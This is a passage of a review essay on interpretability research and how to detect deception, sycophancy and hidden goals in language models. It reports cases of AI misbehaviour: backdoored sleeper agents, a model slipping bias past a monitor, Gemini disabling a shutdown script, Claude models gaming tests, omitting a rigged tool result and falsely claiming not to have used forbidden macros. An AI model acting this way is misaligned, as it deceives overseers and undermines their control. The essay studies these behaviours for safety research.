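The team's remaining basic science now covers models' thinking at several levels of abstraction, so a project doesn't have to follow Olah's recommendation to begin with the smallest components.

In one respect, this is a better argument for looking inside models than the one DeepMind's team gave a year earlier. Reading a model's written reasoning worked so well then that someone following the team's procedure could often stop there. If models write down less of their reasoning, this easiest method will fail more often and researchers will need methods that read activations. But needing those methods urgently doesn't make them reliable, and researchers will still have to check the descriptions. A supporter of the build-up approach would want to test them first on behaviours that people already understand.

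### Ngo, Shah and the value of curiosity

In a comment on DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, who had defended open-ended research in 2023, objected to its whole way of choosing projects. He thought planning for impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo also complained that people, mainly in other parts of AI safety, had settled for marginal improvements and given up on solving the problem.

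Rohin Shah, whose arguments had helped persuade the DeepMind team, replied that many people do think marginal improvements can substantially reduce the risk. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress happens this way.

Ngo conceded that "marginalist" had been a poor choice of word and distinguished three kinds of work. The first mostly serves to influence politicians and company leaders. The second uses engineering to make models more aligned. He wanted more of the third, which is scientific, meaning that it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, people would know in advance. He thought ambitious interpretability had been attempting science, while pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and might end up mostly as persuasion. For instance, research on stopping models from behaving differently under test could help fix them, or it could just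 produce evidence to convince people that there is a problem. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included a great deal of what most people call science.

They still disagreed about whether engineering helps. Ngo thought it could reduce risk, but only if people got lucky, and it could also do harm. Shah thought that its overall effect was substantially positive, and was surprised that Ngo could doubt this while putting the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah's reason was that success in complex situations tends to follow a logistic curve. If $s$ measures how well prepared people are and $p$ is the chance that things go well, a simple version is

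$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \frac{dp}{ds}=p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.05 when $p$ is 5%, so a small improvement does roughly five times as much good when the outcome could easily go either way as when it will almost certainly be bad. Someone who thinks the outcome is fairly open should therefore expect many modest improvements to be worth making.

One of the exceptions Shah mentioned is that people may have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's view is close to this, since he said he couldn't tell whether much AI safety work was good, bad or neutral. The curve can't settle that question. Good proxy tasks might help, because they are meant to show whether a method works, but they would not show whether a working method makes the world safer.

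Another commenter doubted that curiosity was any safer, because it had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that goal aside when it turned to scaling up deep learning and improving measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

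*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the history of the telescope to argue for curiosity. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, and Bau compares this work to pragmatic research. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, improved it with lenses he ground from Murano glass, and impressed the Venetian senate by spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are.

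A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story. Galileo now seems to be doing something like the exploratory work that DeepMind's team recommends, with a new telescope and a promising place to point it. He also owed the telescope to spectacle makers. But he would have failed a test that required a practical use for the moons of Jupiter, and Bau is right that some valuable research would fail such a test too.

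Curiosity alone doesn't favour easy behaviours over hard ones. Bau comes closer to the build-up approach when he suggests that a more fundamental study of deception would trace the intention to create a false belief, including how a model reasons about what others believe. Researchers could study that reasoning in simple stories before looking for it in coding agents.

DeepMind's team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that it might miss some of them by setting deadlines. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this, but they agree that some of the field should ideally do such work. They argue that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it, so the next person should probably choose something more pragmatic. This advice depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, and the team admits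 that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. If enough people followed the advice, it could become wrong even if the scientific arguments stayed the same.

### When researchers optimise the wrong thing

Researchers who work hard enough on a proxy task may get better at it without getting any closer to the goal. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If 95% of the lies in a benchmark came with such an admission, this detector would catch those lies but could still miss every lie told by a model that doesn't write admissions.

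The team proposes to keep asking how the proxy might diverge from the goal, test it on different data, and replace it if necessary. This is sensible, but it is hard to know when a proxy has stopped working if the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet. A researcher can add subtler lies to the benchmark, but only lies that people have thought of and can label. The build-up approach has a similar problem, since a circuit can score well on faithfulness even if nobody has understood it correctly. With an easy behaviour, though, it takes much less work to invent a new test that would expose the mistake.

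In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh thinks that even good proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about how a model works and one for whether a method improves a chosen result. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but the second is easier to read and soon becomes the only one that counts. Methods that use a model's internals are also slower and more expensive than methods that don't. If researchers judge both kinds by the same results, they will keep the methods that beat a simple baseline, which may not be the ones that taught them the most.

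Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which might fail both as a mechanistic explanation and as a practical tool. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the model writing the description could describe reasoning that the activation doesn't contain. The lack of traceability does count against it as a mechanistic explanation, but the evidence that it fails as a practical tool is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate what it found in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and AI agents equipped with it did better than baselines at investigating deliberately misaligned models. An auditor who checks its suggestions can still find it useful, even though it can mislead people.

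DeepMind's team also allows proxy tasks that test understanding. A researcher can use a hypothesis to predict what a model will do, then check whether the prediction comes true. The prediction needs no obvious connection to safety, provided that understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal, but it should concern something other than the researcher's own concepts. A change in the model's behaviour is stronger evidence than a feature label that looks right. Gao and colleagues' prediction that long lists would make a model miscount brackets was a good test of understanding by this standard, although they would still have to argue that studying brackets would help with something important.

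Yogesh's worry applies more strongly to another of the team's proposals, to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks as well. An early-stage method may perform worse than a probe for years before it can do anything a probe can't. The team says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably worked, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to keep funding one that doesn't work yet.

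The team answered "Maybe?" when asked whether it was just giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making advanced AI go well, which it thinks doesn't require complete reverse-engineering. It also concedes that its approach looks less attractive to anyone who expects dangerous AI to be very different from current language models. But such a difference would count against nearly all experimental safety work, and the team doubts that anyone knows which basic findings would carry over to a very different system either.

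In at least one case, the team recommends waiting. Future models may reason by passing vectors from step to step instead of writing text. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but it is so unsure what they will look like that it sees no productive way to study the problem yet. Starting now would probably require building a small model that reasons this way and learning to read it on tasks with known answers.

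## How researchers can know that a model is deceiving, flattering or pursuing a goal

To test a deception detector, researchers need transcripts in which they know that a model was deceiving someone, and others in which they know it was honest. Smith and colleagues looked for the deceptive transcripts in earlier work and concluded that the field doesn't have them. They think this is the main thing holding back research on detecting deception. It is also the biggest obstacle to studying deception now instead of starting with easier behaviours, because researchers can't check their results. Methods outside interpretability have the same problem, since someone who asks a model "did you just lie?" needs the same transcripts to learn how often its answers are right.

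### What a valid example requires

A model's false statement is deceptive only if the model believes it is false and makes it because of what the listener will then believe. Plain errors fail the first condition, as when a model gets a recent event wrong because its training data stops too early.

For the second condition, Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. Only the bluff is strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify. It gives its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining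 when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take an investigation to tell. Until someone does that, a deception detector that doesn't flag this model could be broken or could be right.

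### Role-play, instructions and changed beliefs

Researchers have found it hard to get chat models to deceive people, so they often put the models in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that everything was secure, but its reply included narration that began "I snap to attention". Gemini may have been writing fiction rather than deceiving anyone, like a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar. When Smith and colleagues asked several models how plausible such prompts were, most rated them far less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't establish what a model assumes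 while it is playing the part.

Instructed lying has a similar defect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on pairs of prompts that differ in one word. The prompts ask the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then have it begin the same sentence about the blue whale. The user asked for the pretence, so the model misleads nobody. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, adds that developers have presented some of them as deception probes when the training examples taught them to detect lies.

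A model can also read a description of its situation as an instruction. In one early set of harm-pressure questions, the model was told that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it, Gemma seems to have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the format. Smith and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it may have tried to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

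The prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this claim, whereas a single request to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters it played in MASK. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was being honest, even though its claim would be easy to label as a lie.

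### Ways round the labelling problem

One option is to look for any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is still unclear how to treat fiction. This approach also misses deception by omission, which *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies separately from fabrication. For example, a coding agent could leave a failing test out of a report in which every sentence is true.

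Researchers can also rely on the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, labelling the response deceptive is fairly reliable. But a detector tested this way may only catch explicit admissions, as in the example from DeepMind's team, and any deception that the model doesn't write down will be wrongly labelled honest.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents. In a conversation, researchers have only the model's words, and if it says one thing and later the opposite, it is hard to know which it believes. With an agent, they can also look at what it did. If a coding agent quietly deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passes, the deletion is evidence of what it knew. But real sessions allow more innocent explanations than a constructed test does. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models never deceived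 strategically in such sessions.

Researchers could also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on serious ones. It might, and Smith and colleagues object only that nobody could currently show that it did. A company would want evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because it had fired.

### Whether deception corresponds to anything in the network

Even with perfect labels, there may be nothing in the network for a deception detector to find. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) distinguish intentional descriptions of a model, which treat it as having beliefs and desires ("the model wants the user to think the tests passed"), from algorithmic ones ("this attention head copies the start year"). Interpretability research produces algorithmic descriptions, but deception is an intentional state, and nobody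 has a general account of how to get from algorithmic descriptions to intentional ones.

In the convenient case, one variable in the network matches the intentional state, much as the refusal direction matches a decision to refuse. Angelou and Smith think that many research plans depend on this unstated assumption. But a network might represent the state in several overlapping ways, build it from simpler states, or have no matching variable at all. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can favour a certain kind of attack without representing that attack, because the search produces each instance separately. Angelou and Smith recall the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford or Cambridge and then asks where the university is.

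One proposal is to break strategic deception into the capabilities it probably requires. The model needs some picture of the world, including what other people think, and of itself, such as whether it is in training. It also needs a picture of the particular user. It has to pursue a goal over a long period and, if anyone is reading its reasoning, keep part of that reasoning hidden. Current models have most of these capabilities to some degree and use them in harmless settings, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for an AI to scheme.

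This is a form of the build-up approach. Researchers would start with parts of deception that they can elicit and check, then work towards the whole. For example, to test whether a model keeps track of other people's beliefs, they can write a story in which a character leaves the room before someone moves the keys, and ask where the character will look. That question has a right answer, just as year completion does. The proposal doesn't require small models, though, and some of the parts are poorly defined, since people disagree about what counts as a world model. Researchers would also still have to put the parts back together. A model that tutors a child for several months would use most of the same capabilities, so finding them all active would not show that it was deceiving anyone.

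One reader of the post suggested that if networks represent "the model believes X" in a simple way, researchers could catch all intentional lies by flagging every case in which the model believes X and says the opposite. Smith accepted that this might work for a fact such as Paris being in France but doubted that it would extend to a judgment such as "this safeguard is adequate". He also pointed out that someone can tell people what they want to hear without caring whether it is true. A coding agent might naturally come to report that the tests pass in this way.

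### Harmless thoughts that add up to deception

Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, makes the stronger claim that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". Deceiving people may serve an AI's aims, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to discover that it does.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it shuts down any thought about getting round its operators. The AI notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays before the lab starts work. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about that. It extrapolates from the pattern and calculates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will stall the lab for 200 years. Its thoughts break off each time it looks into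 the delays, so it translates the situation, as it has done with other hard problems, into an abstract network of points and connections like those it uses for strategy games. The solution it finds there is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The plan gets past the reviewers, and none of its steps sets off the training against deception.

Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific, and expects real cases to look stranger. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, asked why the AI would take such an exotic route when something more mundane might do, and Soares agreed the question was fair. The story shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be. It is also a hard case for defining deception. The AI never sets out to make anyone believe something false, so it may not be deceiving anyone by the standard Smith and colleagues use, yet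 its operators would certainly want to be warned.

If Soares is right, a probe trained on recognisably deceptive thoughts will fail just when an AI becomes capable enough to reach the same result without them. That counts against the quicker forms of the direct approach. It is also a problem for Angelou and Smith's proposal, because the parts could combine in a way researchers hadn't studied. Soares thinks developers could either build an AI whose aims deception really wouldn't serve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns start to combine in a harmful way. He thinks the second would take much more mastery of the AI's mind than people expect. This supports seeking the deep understanding Gao wants, but it doesn't favour any particular order of work.

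### Separating kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is easier to label than deception, at least in simple cases. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as 18 − 12 and kept only those the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. If the user then says the answer is 5 and the model agrees, the researchers know it had the right answer available, and they call this sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement, and telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever the answer.

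For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$$

The researchers could use the resulting direction both to detect the behaviour and to steer it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0 point. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, the effects were smaller but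 still selective.

So the model outputs "5" and "6" in the same agreeable way but represents the two cases differently. It is less clear what the difference is, because the user is right in genuine agreement and wrong in sycophantic agreement, and a direction that merely tracked this might separate them too. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty and deception open. They also didn't try to separate deserved praise from flattery, which would have required judging the user's work.

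Whether one probe can detect different kinds of sycophancy can depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on a fact with giving way on an opinion. They trained a probe on factual cases and scored it as DeepMind's team had scored its harm probes, so that 0.5 is guessing. In Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. A researcher who worked only with Gemma would reasonably have concluded that one probe covers both kinds, which is not true of Llama. Steering Llama with a separate vector for each kind also worked better, cutting its sycophancy on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

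These results partly support both approaches. Researchers could separate the behaviours because they had simple questions with known answers, as the build-up approach recommends, but they studied sycophancy itself, in models far larger than GPT-2 Small. Smith and colleagues would add that sycophancy needs this kind of work less than deception does. People can measure sycophancy from a model's answers and train against it, whereas a model that is strategically deceiving its developers might undermine the measurement.

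### Telling a goal from a habit

People often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they can take its main drives for granted. If a dog sneaks towards unattended food, it probably wants the food and thinks nobody is looking. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets an observer guess the third. With a language model, researchers usually know only the actions. Reducing training loss is an obvious candidate for what a model wants, but the model may no more aim to do that than a dog aims to spread its genes.

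As with the whining dog, researchers can change the circumstances so that a goal and a habit would lead to different behaviour. For example, they could tell the coding agent that the user is about to run all the tests again. An agent that writes "all tests pass" out of habit will probably still write it, but one whose goal is to get the user to accept unfinished work has a reason to stop, because the lie would no longer succeed. However, the agent might also take the new sentence as a hint to be careful or a sign that it is being tested. Because a line of text can change a model's beliefs, this test is harder to interpret than it is for a dog, whose beliefs and drives stay much the same from one trial to the next.

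Several combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which combination the model has. This is a limited problem for safety, because a description that predicts what the model will do in new situations is most of what people need. A model can also do serious damage out of habit, even without a goal. But a model with a goal may find new ways to pursue it when someone blocks the old ones, so researchers do need to know whether a behaviour comes from a goal or a habit.

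### Models that researchers have trained to misbehave

Training a model to have a bad trait seems to solve the labelling problem, because the researchers know which trait they trained into it. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, who has led this kind of work at Anthropic, compares such models to laboratory mice. Scientists give a mouse a disease to test treatments, knowing that the results won't always carry over to people.

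Hubinger's team trained "sleeper agents" that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some of them also learned to reason in writing about how to fool their trainers. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the behaviour changed too, which suggests that the reasoning influenced it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an improvising actor's later lines also depend on the script, even though the actor doesn't share the character's motives. Hubinger largely agreed. He guessed that the models were following a deeply ingrained instruction to pursue a deceptive goal. He thought this was acceptable for testing whether safety training removes the behaviour, but more of a problem for interpretability, where it matters how the behaviour got into the network.

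Traits that researchers plant in a model can be unrealistically easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The study compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after this training. Adding the difference back into the model made it write text like its training material. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the trait less well. A method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore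 be detecting a side effect of the narrow training, which would be absent if the model had acquired a goal naturally.

The known answer is also less certain than it looks, because this kind of training shapes what a model does, and researchers still have to check what it believes. Training a model on invented documents sometimes fails to implant a false belief, especially an implausible one. Many models trained to lie confess as soon as they are asked. Researchers can train these models not to confess, but then they can no longer confirm the belief by asking.

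Newer models address part of this problem. For *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trained 13 models that discuss their hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it in their answers. One kind does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a model that steers business customers who ask about renting chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies having this aim. In both cases, researchers can find evidence of what the model denies in its reasoning or its advice. These are better examples than a model in a spy story, but researchers still chose the secrets and trained the models to deny them.

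### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

A common argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently clever AI could fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but in 2025 he argued that it would not provide them. He wrote that people who make the argument see the flaws in testing behaviour but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Existing tools miss things, and without ground truth it is hard to tell how much. Researchers can't show that a model contains no deception unless they know they haven't overlooked it, and nobody can say whether understanding 99% of the network would be enough. A capable AI might also learn to organise its computation in ways that the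 tools can't read. He was less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research.

A reader suggested that the ambitious side could avoid the problem if people understood 99.9% of a model, because they could then run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, by strict tests such as causal scrubbing, existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda thought the idea might help if anyone could do it, but worried that a part people believed they understood could still carry hidden information, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

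He concluded that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Probes that take little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger checks that take more when they fire, and steering could keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. This means the build-up approach must give up its largest promise, Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie, unless AIs doing research make progress that people can't. It can still pursue the more modest aim of learning how much a method misses, and easy behaviours are a good place to do that.

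The argument strengthens the case for the direct approach, because a detector only has to catch some deception that the other safeguards miss, rather than be nearly perfect. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning each miss 10% of lies. If their failures are independent, only 1% of lies get past both, but if they miss the same lies, 10% do, and the probe adds nothing. To find out which is true, researchers need lies they have identified without either tool. So far, the lies they can be surest of are mostly ones they planted themselves.

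## What direct study of hard behaviours has found

Since 2025, researchers have studied several hard behaviours directly, in both commercial models and models they trained to misbehave. Some of these studies depended on looking inside the model. In others, researchers answered most of their question by reading what the model wrote or by changing its prompt.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

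When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the drop did not mean it had become perfectly aligned. Jack Lindsey's team wanted to know what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

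The team found a steering vector for evaluation awareness by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, Sonnet misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

If the vector represents only the model's suspicion that it is being tested, 8% is a better guide than 0% to how Sonnet would act in a real situation of the same kind. But a vector made this way contains every difference between the model's activations on the two prompts. A model with that suspicion may also become more cautious, so subtracting the vector could remove some of its caution too. In that case, the steering would have caused some of the misalignment it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this work.

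Researchers could subtract random vectors of the same size to see whether any disturbance makes the model misbehave, but this would not show whether the evaluation-awareness vector also removes caution. Tests so realistic that the model has nothing to suspect would be a more convincing check, but they are hard to build, which is why Anthropic needed steering. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the original 0%, but much weaker reason to trust the 8%.

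### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind investigated another alarming result without using the model's internals. In a test designed by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, a model works through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model is told that requesting the next problem will shut down the computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

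Gemini's resistance to shutdown looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning was mostly about finishing the problems it had been given. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the resistance came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared.

The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence than the written reasoning, because a model can leave its motives out of what it writes. It shows that Gemini's behaviour in this test can be explained without a survival drive, though Gemini might not accept shutdown in every situation. A model that wanted to survive might also obey a clear order if it expected to be caught disobeying.

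Google DeepMind describes the study as an initial attempt at an easier problem than catching a schemer. Gemini misbehaved openly and often enough for researchers to rerun the test with different prompts. If a model schemed rarely and tried to avoid detection, its behaviour might be harder to reproduce.

### Probes for deception and vectors for sycophancy

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked whether a probe trained on simple lies could detect more serious ones. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For one set of training examples, they told the model to make true or false statements about simple facts. Another set used short role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more elaborate situations, including one in which the model, acting as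 a stock trader, hides its insider trading from its manager, and others in which it deliberately does badly on a safety test.

The probes separated honest from deceptive responses very well, scoring between 0.96 and 0.999 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger a false alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. This supports the build-up approach's premise that tools carry over from easy cases to hard ones, at least for probes.

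Google DeepMind's team calls the study a nice proof of concept. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues already knew from the scenarios and the text which responses were deceptive, and it is unclear whether a model playing a trader in a story is deceiving anyone. A 1% false alarm rate would also mean 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary responses. The researchers concluded that their probes were promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

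*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, including Lindsey, applied a similar comparison to sycophancy, evil intentions and a tendency to make things up. The researchers had a language model turn a description of each trait into pairs of opposing system prompts, questions to ask and instructions for scoring the answers. One prompt might encourage flattery while the other discouraged it. Subtracting the average activations for answers without the trait from those for answers with it gave a vector for the trait.

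Adding the vector to either of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, made them more sycophantic. The researchers also trained these models on datasets that brought out bad traits. The further a model moved along a trait's vector during training, the more strongly it showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 across the traits and models. They could also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, so that the model had less need to learn the trait. Google DeepMind's team finds this kind of work exciting but notes that it has to compete with simply improving the training data.

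The vector was useful for predicting and limiting a change that training was about to cause. It wasn't needed to discover that these models were sycophantic, because another language model could score their answers. The vector also reflected whatever the prompts and scoring instructions counted as sycophancy. This may matter because Vennemeyer and colleagues later found separate directions for false agreement and excessive praise.

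### A hidden goal with clues in the training data

A hidden goal is harder to score than flattery because the person checking for it has to explain why the model behaves as it does. Anthropic set this problem in its 2025 practice audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models liked and to keep this aim secret.

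Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it began to exploit the five they had held back as well. It could also learn a new bias from its prompt. In one example, the researchers gave it several news articles, including one about reward models' bias towards code blocks, and asked about a solar panel mentioned in another. The model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

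These tests are valuable because they distinguish a general goal from a collection of 47 habits. But the researchers still define a goal by behaviour. They consider a model to have a goal if its actions are consistent with pursuing that goal in many settings, including new ones.

Four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, attempts to elicit hidden information from the model, and searches through the data, and each found the small set of documents about biases.

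The fastest team used an SAE to find those documents, though semantic search would have worked too. In a later comparison, Marks and colleagues found other ways of using SAEs that beat this kind of search. Because there were only four teams, which differed in size and background, they could not confidently conclude which tool was best.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may have been unrealistically easy because they stated the relevant knowledge in a small part of the training data, whereas a natural goal could develop from many small influences in training. The obvious next test was to audit without access to the training data.

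### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, gave auditors a way to attempt this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that describes activations the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds them the reconstructor. They work like this:

1. The researchers take an activation from one layer of the original model, at one token.
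2. They insert it into the verbaliser's prompt, where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, produces a new list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when these numbers are close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

To measure success, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

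$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions still left out a good deal.

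The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This helped keep the descriptions readable, but it also trained the verbaliser to match Claude's picture of what a model's thoughts sound like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this step must have introduced unknown biases.

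The two copies might also develop a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

### What the descriptions showed in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The clearest success was with a strange but fairly harmless problem in an early version of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the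 original language. They later found such examples, which gave them a check that did not depend on any interpretability tool.

Another case resembles the coding agent that reports tests it never ran. The researchers asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The system prompt included a statement that users could not see the tool's output, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

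The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only when Opus gave the wrong report, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the idea that Opus had worked out the answer early and relied on it. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

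This explanation is more informative than one from a log, but it covers only one rigged example. A false report about a long coding session could have a very different cause.

Anthropic found a more worrying case in the training transcripts of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model never wrote that it was trying to mislead anyone.

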